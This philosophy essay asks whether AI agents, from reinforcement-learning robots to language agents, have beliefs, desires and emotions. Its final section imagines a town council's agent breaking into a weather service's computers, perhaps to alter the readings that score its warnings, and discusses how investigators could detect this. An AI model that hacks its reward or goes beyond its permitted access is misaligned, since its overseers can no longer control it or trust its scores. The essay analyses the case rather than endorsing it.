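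The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* suggests that economists have largely ignored Jeffrey's theory because they distrust any talk of beliefs and desires that goes beyond what choices reveal. James Joyce thinks the theory is right on this point, and that we shouldn't expect preferences alone to determine what someone believes. To determine those beliefs, he would add conditions on which things the person finds more likely than others. Richard Bradley gets the same result by extending the person's preferences to conditional propositions, of the form "if this is so, then that is so".

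### The preferences of an irrational agent

Real people also make mistakes, which makes the problem worse. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, have in mind machines that would learn what people want by watching them. They suppose that the observer already knows exactly what a person would do in every situation, so further watching can't help. The observer has to split this behaviour into a "reward function", which specifies how much the person wants each action in each situation, and a "planner", which turns those wants into behaviour and includes all the person's good sense, biases and mistakes.

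Any reward function will fit if one chooses the planner to suit it. Suppose that the walker always steps back from thin ice. All of these account for it:

| What she wants | How she plans |
|---|---|
| To stay alive | Sensibly, with ordinary human failings |
| To drown | By reliably choosing whatever serves her aims worst |
| Nothing | By doing the same things whatever she wants |
| To make exactly the movements she makes | By taking whatever is most rewarding at that moment |

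Most people would say that the first is obviously the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given description, and argue that it is not:

1. Any pair of wants and planner has to generate all her behaviour, so no pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself.
2. The pair on which she wants nothing adds almost nothing to her behaviour, so it is among the simplest.
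3. Reversing both her wants and her planning adds little more than two minus signs. So the pair on which she wants to drown is about as simple as the sensible one.
4. The sensible pair has to say which of her actions are mistakes, and how large each mistake is. People will pay more for goods after seeing an irrelevant high number, for example, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. All this detail probably makes the sensible pair more complex than the one on which she wants nothing.

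Step 4 is a conjecture, which they support with evidence that human judgements of rationality are variable and disputed. The other steps hold for any programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly, but not for every language, because one could design a language that gave the sensible pair a very short name. Step 3 doesn't depend on step 4, so even if the conjecture is false, we can't use simplicity to distinguish the walker's wants from their exact opposites.

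Yet people constantly judge what others want and when they are mistaken, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what humans are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. They call these assumptions "normative" and argue that nobody could derive them from observation alone.

### What is missing from the evidence, and what is missing from the mind

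The mathematics is the same whether or not there is a fact about what the walker believes or wants. If beliefs and desires are nothing more than a convenient summary of her choices, there is no such fact, and neither 1/2 nor 3/4 is her real credence that the ice will hold. On the representationalist view, her credence is a state that helps to produce her choices, so one of the numbers may be correct even if we can't tell which from any of her choices.

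It also does not support the claim that belief and desire are really one state. Both descriptions of the walker contain a credence and a desirability. The formulas show that we can change the two together without changing her preferences, but they do not show that we can drop either one.

Simplicity may still favour a mechanism with two parts, even though, as Armstrong and Mindermann's pairs show, an observer can't use it to decide which part to call a want. The shortest program that produces a mouse's behaviour might well combine a record of what the lever brings with a record of how good the drink is. Both records remain in the description on which the mouse wants nothing, but there the whole program is labelled "planner".

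The devaluation experiments can also be redescribed in terms of what a mouse would do, since a complete list would include pressing less after eating its fill of chocolate. They are still better evidence than ordinary choices, because the experimenter knows which factor he has changed. Evidence from inside the brain also helps, because it can bear on the parts of the system as well as its output, as it did when Manusky and colleagues suppressed one region and the mice became sensitive to value again.

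A theory of what desire is can also exclude some descriptions. On Smith's definition, someone who desires to drown is disposed to bring it about that she drowns. The walker who always steps back has no such disposition, so a functionalist can reject the second row of the table without further observation. This is a reasonable assumption of the sort that Armstrong and Mindermann say people need. But it helps less with the depressed man, whose days at home look much the same whether or not he still wants to work. One could try something like a devaluation test and tell him that his firm has cancelled the project. If he had wanted to finish it, he should be disappointed, and perhaps also relieved that he no longer has to try. If he had stopped caring about it, the news should not affect him emotionally.

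## What this means for attributing beliefs, desires and emotions to artificial agents

To find out whether a depressed man still wants to work, people can watch him, question him and perhaps scan his brain. Engineers can study an artificial agent far more thoroughly, because they can read every number inside it, change one, and run the agent again in the same situation. But they still can't tell from this which numbers, if any, amount to a belief or a desire. Some designers have tried to settle this in advance by building one part of the system for beliefs and another for desires.

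### Agents with separate parts for facts and goals

The clearest example is belief-desire-intention software. Its designers drew on Michael Bratman's theory of practical reasoning, which holds that forming an intention saves time because the person stops considering options that conflict with it. According to *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (Ward, 2025), these models explicitly represent the agent's states, and the agent selects its intentions based on its beliefs to satisfy its desires.

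Suppose the town council installs such a program at the lake. One list contains sensor readings, such as "the ice by the jetty is four centimetres thick". Another contains goals, such as "nobody walks on thin ice". The program uses both lists to form an intention to raise its only red flag by the jetty at noon, and then ignores any plan that needs the flag elsewhere.

Belief and desire are literally distinct existences in this program, because the council can delete the goal and leave every reading in place. But the programmers wrote two lists because they already had the standard view in mind, so the program is no evidence that minds must work this way. Calling a list "beliefs" doesn't make its entries beliefs, either. A fuel gauge also tracks how much fuel is left, and few people would say it believes anything.

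Other agents learn from experience through reinforcement learning, in which engineers train them with numerical rewards. Some of these agents learn a *world model*, which predicts what each action will lead to, and a separate estimate of how much reward each outcome brings. Others learn only how much reward each action tends to lead to.

Suppose two robots carry parcels to a hut on the far shore. The road is slow and brings a reward of 6. Crossing the ice brings 10 if the robot arrives and −20 if it falls in, which happens on one trip in ten. After many trips, the owner changes the penalty for falling in to −50.

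| | Robot with a world model | Robot that learned only how actions turn out |
|---|---|---|
| What it has stored about crossing | 90 per cent arrive, 10 per cent fall in; arriving is worth 10, falling in −20 | Crossing is worth 7 |
| What it does at first | Crosses, because 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−20) = 7 | Crosses, because 7 is more than 6 |
| What it does once the penalty is −50 | Takes the road, because 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−50) = 4 | Goes on crossing until enough falls have lowered the 7 |

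The robot with a world model can use the new penalty at once, like the mice that had the shorter training. The other robot resembles the mice that had formed a habit. Its 7 can't be split into an opinion about the ice and an attitude to falling in, because it would have learned the same number if it fell in on one trip in five and the penalty for each fall were only 5 (0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−5) = 7).

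That number is a possible counterexample to the cognitive-conative dichotomy. It can be wrong, because crossing might really be worth 3 on average, and further trips would then tend to lower it. It also makes the robot cross. A Humean might say that the number is a belief about future reward and that the robot's only desire is for reward. But Ward warns that a trained agent may not have adopted its reward function as its goal, and a robot can keep crossing after its owner has stopped giving rewards.

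But the dichotomy covers only intentional states, so it matters whether the 7 represents anything. One test is whether the robot can use the number for anything besides selecting an action, such as advising another robot or working out what the ice must be like. The simplest robots of this kind can't. In them, the number therefore seems closer to a habit than to an opinion about crossing, and a Humean doesn't have to classify it as a belief or a desire.

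### A town of language agents

A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, is a network with a huge number of adjustable weights. Engineers don't design one part of it for facts and another for goals. The network turns text into patterns of activity called activations, and uses them to compute a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word. Engineers first adjust the weights until the network predicts existing text well, then train it further on sample conversations and people's ratings of its answers. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) warn against concluding that such a model can *only* predict words. They call this mistake the "redescription fallacy", because it treats the task that shaped a system as a complete description of what the system does.

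A *language agent* adds a memory and a planning routine to such a model. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, argue that on most theories of belief and desire, language agents have both. Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues built in 2023. Each inhabitant starts with a written backstory, which includes its job, its relationships and its goals. From then on the program repeats a few steps:

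1. It records what the agent observes as English sentences in a "memory stream".
2. The language model scores these memories for importance and picks out the relevant ones.
3. From them it draws more general conclusions about the agent's values and relationships.
4. It writes a plan for the day, which it can revise as things happen.

One agent's backstory included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The agent met every other resident, invited them all, asked what they would like to do at the party, and used their suggestions.

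Someone who identifies belief and desire with patterns of behaviour can easily find one here, since the conversations have little in common except the party. Fodor's theory also seems to fit. It requires states that can be true or false, that cause behaviour, and that roughly follow the generalisations of everyday psychology. The sentences in the memory stream appear to meet all three conditions, and Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini remark that these agents have a language of thought, which is English.

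Some accounts of belief and desire limit which artificial agents can have these states. On Schwitzgebel's account, the full pattern of a belief includes conscious experience, so an agent without experience could be at most a borderline believer. If desiring something means being disposed to take pleasure in it, an agent that can't feel pleasure has no desires. Anyone who defines belief by the findings of human psychology, as Porot and Mandelbaum in effect do, may find that information an agent stores in a text file doesn't behave like a human belief.

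The way the agent stores its desires matters for the dispute about belief and desire. On Fodor's theory, the belief that there will be a party and the desire for one involve the same sentence in different boxes. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini instead find both states in one box, the memory stream, where a sentence meaning *P* is the belief that *P* and a sentence like "You desire that *P*" is the desire that *P*. The desire therefore looks like a belief about what the agent wants, which might encourage those who think desires are beliefs. A Humean can still say that the two kinds of sentence have different roles, because the desire sentence works more like an order than a report. An ordinary belief about one's desires can be false, but writing this sentence creates the desire. If a programmer added "You desire to close the café" by mistake, the agent would presumably set about closing it.

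The sentences also might not cause behaviour in virtue of what they mean. Many recent models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Millière and Buckner cite evidence that the validity of this reasoning can have surprisingly little to do with whether the answer is correct, and that models can even do better after training on nonsensical reasoning. Similarly, a sentence in a memory file might affect what the agent does, but not in the way a belief with that content would. Engineers could test this by adding "The café has burnt down" to the file. If the agent acquires the belief, it should move the party, stop sending people to the café for lunch, and perhaps ask after the owner. If it only stops using the word "café", it has not acquired the belief.

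According to Millière and Buckner, Butlin raises a different doubt about the desires. He counts a system as an agent if it can learn to choose actions that help it reach a goal over several steps, as many language agents arguably can. For desires, he also requires that the system use its goals in practical reasoning and acquire a coherent set of them through learning. The party was in the backstory from the beginning, so the agent did not learn to want it. The learning requirement seems too strict as a test for a single desire, because a newborn baby wants milk without having learned to. It is a more reasonable test of whether the agent has its own point of view from which the party matters.

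### Does the model have a mind without the files?

The files make it easier to attribute beliefs and desires to language agents. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) are more cautious about the model itself. They think there is strong evidence that language models represent the world internally, but they leave open whether the models are disposed to act in the stable ways that belief and desire require.

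Their best evidence for representation comes from the board game Othello. Li and colleagues trained a small model on lists of moves from Othello games, without describing the rules or the board. They then trained *probes*, simple programs that predict a particular fact from a model's activations. The probes predicted whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, and were wrong only 1.7 per cent of the time. The activations could contain this information without the model using it, so researchers altered them to change the colour of a square. The model then produced moves that were legal on the altered board.

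Later research suggests, however, that the model relies on a large collection of local rules, some of which conflict, instead of one consistent picture of the board. Millière and Buckner add that there is no evidence that it plays out future moves to win. So it represents the board but does not seem to have any desires about the game. Fodor could regard that representation as a first step towards belief. Robert Stalnaker, however, defines believing something as being disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if it were true. On views like his, a system without desires has no beliefs either.

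Other games provide evidence about action. Mei and colleagues (2024) had models play games in which players divide money or decide whether to trust one another. An earlier version of ChatGPT made more generous offers after it had played the recipient, while a later version's offers did not change. Goldstein and Levinstein think such behaviour suggests planning but does not prove it.

The most serious problem, in their view, is that slightly rewording a question can greatly change a model's behaviour. One possible reply is that each conversation creates a separate agent. An agent playing chess in one conversation would want to win, and would have no interest in a poem that another agent wrote in a different conversation. Alternatively, the model may have a single lasting goal, such as pleasing whoever is asking, and say different things to different people to achieve it.

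A wish to please explains the changes too easily, because almost any answer fits if we assume the user wanted to hear it. The same problem arose for the walker, since any behaviour fits some combination of wants and planning. To test the explanation, we would need users whose wishes are known independently, preferably including some who say they want an unwelcome truth. Treating each conversation as a separate agent is more plausible, but it makes beliefs and desires very short-lived, and it doesn't help if the model changes its answer within one conversation because of a misplaced comma.

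Cappelen and Dever (2025) consider this caution unnecessary. They argue that people consistently and literally say that chatbots answer questions, and that answering presupposes beliefs and intentions. Whatever justifies saying that a chatbot answers would therefore also justify attributing beliefs to it. But a driver may say that a navigation app answered when she asked for the quickest route, and she would not infer that the app has beliefs about traffic. Either "answer" has a weaker sense that does not presuppose belief, or everyday speech is a poor guide to which systems have beliefs.

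### What would count as finding a belief?

Suppose the council replaces its old program with a language agent, which reads the sensors and gives advice to anyone who messages it. Engineers find a pattern of activity inside the model that seems to go with the claim that the ice is thin. Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein proposed four conditions for calling such a pattern a belief in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024):

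| Condition | What it requires | At the lake |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The representation tracks the truth | The pattern usually appears when the ice is thin and not when it is thick |
| Coherence | It fits logically with the others | When the model represents the ice as thin, it does not also represent it as thick |
| Uniformity | The same method of reading it works for every subject | A probe that can read "the ice is thin" can also read "Paris is in France" |
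| Use | The model relies on it in producing its output | Removing the pattern changes the advice to walkers |

Each condition comes in degrees, and none is enough by itself. Herrmann and Levinstein expect many structures in a model to satisfy coherence approximately, including some unrelated to what the model takes to be true. Accuracy alone may also mislead, because a probe can find a feature that merely correlates with truth in the sentences used to train the probe.

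Levinstein and Herrmann showed in 2024 that this is a real danger. They took probes trained to tell true statements from false ones and tested them on the negations of the same statements. The probes did worse than chance. A probe that had found the model's own record of what is true should have done as well on "The ice is not thick" as on "The ice is thick". Perhaps these probes had learned to recognise something like the simple, positive sentences common in an encyclopedia. Millière and Buckner judged in 2026 that the methods in use still do not meet the four conditions.

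If a probe fails to find a belief, the model may still have one. Millière and Buckner describe a more informative test, using grammar as the example. Suppose a model wrongly continues a sentence about one key with "are". If a probe finds that the model has represented the subject as plural, and changing that representation makes the model write "is", the error probably came from misrepresenting the subject. Researchers could run the equivalent test at the lake by finding a case in which the agent wrongly tells someone that the ice is safe, and correcting only its representation of the thickness. If its advice changed to match, and it also stopped recommending the ice for sledges, it would be natural to say that it had held a false belief.

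Uniformity is the condition that matters most for whether belief is a distinct kind of state. If one method could identify everything a model takes to be true, on any subject, the model would have the kind of common inner state that representationalists expect. If engineers instead needed separate probes for ice, geography and arithmetic, "belief" would name several things, at least in that model. Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge that on many accounts belief requires no internal representation, so a follower of Brandom could accept that separate probes are needed without concluding that the model has no beliefs.

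Degrees of belief are harder still to measure. Keeling and Street (2025) examine the main ways of finding out how confident a model is, and consider none of them reliable:

- One can *ask* the model how sure it is, but its answer is partly a matter of chance, because it chooses its words at random from the likely ones.
- One can ask the same question many times and count the answers, but the count depends on a setting that users control, which makes the choice of words more or less random.
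- One can look up the probability that the model gives to each word, but a probability for a word is not a probability for a claim.

The probabilities a model gives to words don't settle how confident it is in a claim. Suppose someone asks the council's agent whether the ice is safe, and the model gives a probability of 0.5 to beginning its answer with "No", 0.2 to "Unfortunately" and 0.3 to "It". Its confidence that the ice is unsafe might be 0.5, 0.7 or, if the answers beginning with "It" would continue "isn't safe", 1. It might be none of these, because the model may have learned to begin cautiously whatever the facts are. Reisenzein's formula for fear and Lewis's equation both start from a number for how strongly someone believes something, so neither applies to a model until someone can supply that number.

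Chalmers (2025) suggests that researchers look for "generalized propositional attitudes", which resemble beliefs and desires but need not share every feature of the human ones. This seems sensible for research, and it fits psychologists' findings that people's beliefs have no sharp boundary with alief and religious credence. The approach doesn't settle whether these attitudes are of two distinct kinds, since a generalized belief and a generalized desire could still be one state.

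### Wanting, or only choosing

A model's choices reveal desires only if they stay consistent when the question is asked in different ways. Suppose the council's agent has money for either a fence or a rescue boat, and recommends whichever the message mentions first. Its choices show a tendency to pick the first item, but give little evidence about whether it wants the fence or the boat. Ward reports that language models do sometimes adapt for seemingly arbitrary reasons like this. He is more willing to attribute goals to a system that adapts its behaviour to the same end in many different environments.

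But consistency is not enough either. An agent with a fixed rule to recommend the fence would be consistent, as were the mice that went on pressing the lever after drinking their fill. We could adapt the test Manusky and colleagues gave the mice by telling the agent that every child in the town has moved away, without mentioning fences. If it wanted the fence for the children's sake, its recommendation should change, because the fence would have nobody to protect. If we told it instead that the fence would fall over in the first storm, its recommendation should also change, this time because of a belief about means. If each kind of news had its own effect inside the model as well as on what it recommends, that would be better evidence for separate beliefs and desires than any number of consistent choices.

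Even a successful test might not satisfy Helm, who thinks a chess computer has goals but no desires. Heathwood, a philosopher of wellbeing whom Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss, similarly separates being disposed to get something from being genuinely attracted to it. A person may feel driven to switch on every radio she passes without finding it appealing. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest that a language agent might count as genuinely attracted to an action if it arrived at the action by reasoning from its basic goals, and not through a fault or a habit. This distinguishes normal from abnormal working, but the chess computer also works normally when it reasons its way to a move, so the suggestion does not capture what Helm thinks the computer lacks.

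### Representations of emotion in a language model

Sofroniew and colleagues have looked for emotions inside Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (2026) describes their method and questions their findings. They chose 171 human emotion concepts and had the model write stories depicting each one. From these stories they derived a direction for each emotion in the space of the model's possible activations. "Steering" the model by pushing its activity along one of these directions changed its behaviour.

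So these patterns meet a version of the use condition, but it is less clear what they represent. On one hypothesis, the model has internal states that function like emotions and drive what it does, though it could have such states without feeling anything. On the other, the model represents what kind of situation it is in, and the patterns look emotional only because people use emotional language to describe situations. For example, a story about desperation is likely to contain a deadline and a hero with few options left, so a pattern derived from such stories might represent having few options.

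Both hypotheses predict that steering will change behaviour. According to *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, Sofroniew and colleagues concede that details of the settings may partly confound their patterns, but this understates the difficulty. The 171 directions were chosen in advance from a human vocabulary. A search limited to these directions can't detect any activity in the model that drives its behaviour but is unrelated to all of them.

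A pattern may also respond to words instead of what they mean. Keeman (2026), in *Whether, Not Which*, points out that studies claiming to find "emotion circuits" in language models used texts with explicit emotion words, so the circuits might detect only words like "devastated". Keeman also distinguishes registering that a text is emotional from identifying which emotion it expresses, and reports that language models can have one ability without the other. Neither ability amounts to having an emotion, since a nurse, for example, can see that a patient is terrified without being afraid herself.

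Suppose, though, that a pattern for fear does drive the council's agent. Engineers strengthen it, and the agent closes every path to the lake. This alone doesn't show that the state is conative, because strengthening the agent's *belief* that the ice is thin would have had the same effect. The engineers need to measure what else has changed:

- If the agent now gives a lower figure for the thickness of the ice, or a higher one for the chance of an accident, the pattern is at least partly cognitive.
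- If its figures stay the same, but it will now give up much more to prevent an accident of a given probability, the pattern looks conative.
- If both change, the engineers can try to produce one change without the other. Success would suggest a compound, as the dichotomy allows.
- If they find no way to separate the changes, the pattern is a candidate for a single state that does both jobs.

The last result would be the most interesting, but it would be hard to establish, since the engineers might not have found the right place to intervene. They would also have to be sure that the agent's figures express what it represents and are not just cautious talk. The situational hypothesis predicts mostly cognitive changes, so the experiment would also help to decide between the two readings of Sofroniew's results.

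A defender of Reisenzein's theory would look instead for a signal that a new belief conflicts with a desire. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini imagine adding a step in which a language agent's model judges how far an action has promoted the agent's goals, and they mention Schroeder's view that pleasure represents a net gain in the satisfaction of desires. An agent with this step would have a mechanism much like the one Reisenzein describes. For Helm, a single pattern for fear would be far from enough. He would ask whether an agent that fears for a child also shows something like relief when the child is safe, and whether these reactions share a focus on the child rather than on the word "child".

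### Can a language model commit itself?

On Monday, a council's artificial agent tells a walker that the ice by the jetty will hold her, and cites a sensor when she asks how it knows. On Tuesday, in a new conversation, it tells her companion that nobody should have gone near the jetty all week. A person who said both things would have to take one of them back. Whether the agent has to do the same depends on whether it claimed anything.

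Hattangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that the words a language model produces mean nothing. In their example, a woman called Sita says that a bat is stuck in the window. She believes it is the animal, but everyone else can see that it is the kind used in sport. Most people would judge that what she said is false, although the obvious interpretation would make it true. So what she meant by "bat" depends on her intention. They argue that the same holds for expressions in general, and that language models have no such intentions. They accept that people can still learn true things from a model's words.

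The example shows that intentions matter when Sita speaks, but it is less clear that a model has nothing that plays the same role. Millière and Buckner explain that as a model processes a sentence, it adjusts its representation of each word based on the others. In "The student chose the class because it was easy", this lets the model link "it" to the class. If the representation behind "bat" resembles the one behind "wing" and not the one behind "cricket", something inside the model favours one meaning. Hattangadi and Schoubye can answer that favouring a meaning is not the same as intending it. But whether models have intentions is part of the dispute, so their argument can't settle it without further support.

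Poibeau's *Factuality Beyond Reference in LLMs* argues that a model can refer successfully and still produce false or unstable statements, a problem that debates about reference don't address. In the earlier example, "the jetty" referred to the same jetty on both days. Poibeau draws on Brandom and focuses instead on assertion, commitment and accountability.

Sambrotta (2026), in *Commentary on "LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons"*, uses Brandom's ideas to argue that language models only simulate assertion, even though they offer reasons, respond to challenges and withdraw claims when prompted. On this account, a person who follows a rule can treat her own performance as correct or incorrect, whereas models merely conform to patterns in how words follow one another. Adults who correct a child also treat her as having undertaken a commitment and hold her to it, while engineers who correct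 a model only adjust its statistics.

Part of this argument comes close to the redescription fallacy, because it infers what a model can do from how engineers trained it. Some research suggests that training can produce more than associations between words. Wu and colleagues (2025) found that a network trained on simple computer programs had learned a general procedure for tracking what each variable stands for, whatever the names and values were. But Kim and colleagues (2025) suggest that what a language model has learned about the world can override its general procedure for working through syllogisms.

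But better reasoning would not completely answer Sambrotta, because a system can follow rules perfectly without undertaking any commitments, as a pocket calculator does when it adds. Leighton's *Do LLMs Speak?* (2026) separates rule-following from commitment more clearly. *Norm-sensitivity* is the ability to track the norms of a language and adapt to them, which Leighton thinks language models have to a sophisticated degree. *Norm-responsibility* is the ability to own one's commitments and be accountable for them, which Leighton thinks they lack entirely. Confusing the two may let developers and institutions escape responsibility for harm that their systems cause.

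If the agent isn't responsible for what it told the walker, perhaps somebody else is. A company can owe money although it has no feelings, because people act for it. Similarly, on the "proxy assertion" view, a chatbot makes claims on somebody's behalf. Sambrotta rejects this because in most conversations with a chatbot we can't identify anyone it speaks for. That objection is good when someone asks a general chatbot about medieval history, but much weaker at the lake, where the council put up a notice telling people to ask its agent about the ice. The council may not know what the agent said on Monday, but on Geurts's account people can have commitments without knowing it.

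Another suggestion, which Sambrotta finds helpful, is that people who talk to chatbots engage in a kind of make-believe, treating the words *as if* someone had asserted them. This may describe someone who says good night to a chatbot, but it does not describe the walker well. She was not pretending when she stepped onto the ice because of what the agent told her.

To have commitments of its own, an agent must persist from one conversation to the next, which a model without a memory cannot do reliably. If it advises a user on Monday, her companion must be able to object to the same agent on Tuesday. If each conversation is a separate agent, as Goldstein and Levinstein suggest, Tuesday's agent cannot retract Monday's claim, just as one person cannot break another's promise. A memory file like those in the Smallville simulation would help, provided the agent consults it.

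The agent must also retract claims for good reasons. Her companion could test this by objecting twice, once with a good reason (the sensor is frozen) and once with a bad one (he has a feeling about the jetty). An agent that backs down equally fast both times isn't keeping track of what it is entitled to say. A retraction must also change what the agent does afterwards. If it learns that the sensor was frozen, it should stop relying on the reading and warn everyone who acted on it.

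Engineers could probably build an agent that did all this. On Brandom's account, the agent's users would then have good grounds to keep score for it, much as adults do for a child who is starting to talk. Sambrotta rejects this comparison, arguing that a child partly grasps the norms of inference while a model responds only to statistical ones. But if the agent gave up claims for good reasons and not for bad ones, in cases unlike any in its training, it would be hard to say what the child grasps that the agent does not. Leighton's point would still stand, because somebody ought to compensate the walker and the agent can't do so, even if it admits its mistake.

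### One break-in on four accounts

Suppose the council's agent breaks into the weather service's computers, and investigators have to explain why. The agent may have wanted better forecasts, or it may have been trying to alter the readings that the council uses to score the agent's warnings. The break-in alone is consistent with either motive.

The investigators can look at which files the agent opened and whether it stopped once it had the forecasts. They can also run copies of it in a sealed simulation, with the scoring switched off but the forecasts still out of reach. If copies repeatedly break in only when there is a score to improve, the agent was probably after the score. Asking the agent would add less, because its account of its own reasoning may have little to do with what caused the break-in.

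Defenders of all four positions could accept the result of this experiment, but they would disagree about how to describe it and what further evidence to look for.

| Position | What one may say about the agent | What evidence it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Belief and desire are two distinct kinds of state | It wanted a high score and believed that altering the readings would bring one | Changes inside the model that alter its view of the facts without altering what it pursues, and the reverse |
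| Talk of belief keeps track of commitments | It acted as if committed to a plan. To say that it *believed* something in the full sense, one must be able to hold it to the claim | How it responds to challenges, whether it keeps or retracts claims across conversations, and who answers for it |
| Emotions show the division to be false | It had a goal, and may have had factual beliefs, but it desired or feared nothing unless something mattered to it | Whether its responses to threats, successes and losses form a consistent pattern around the same thing, including in new cases |
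| Desires are beliefs, or one state can be both | It took itself to have a reason to alter the readings, and this judgement was itself its desire | Whether changing its judgement about its reasons always changes what it pursues, with no separate goal to adjust |

The council hardly needs to know which description is right to prevent another break-in. It can stop rewarding the agent for its score, or keep it away from the readings. The question matters more if someone proposes to punish the agent, apologise to it for switching it off, or excuse the council on the ground that the agent acted for itself. The investigators' experiment can show what the agent was pursuing, but not whether anything mattered to it or whether it could be held responsible for what it did.
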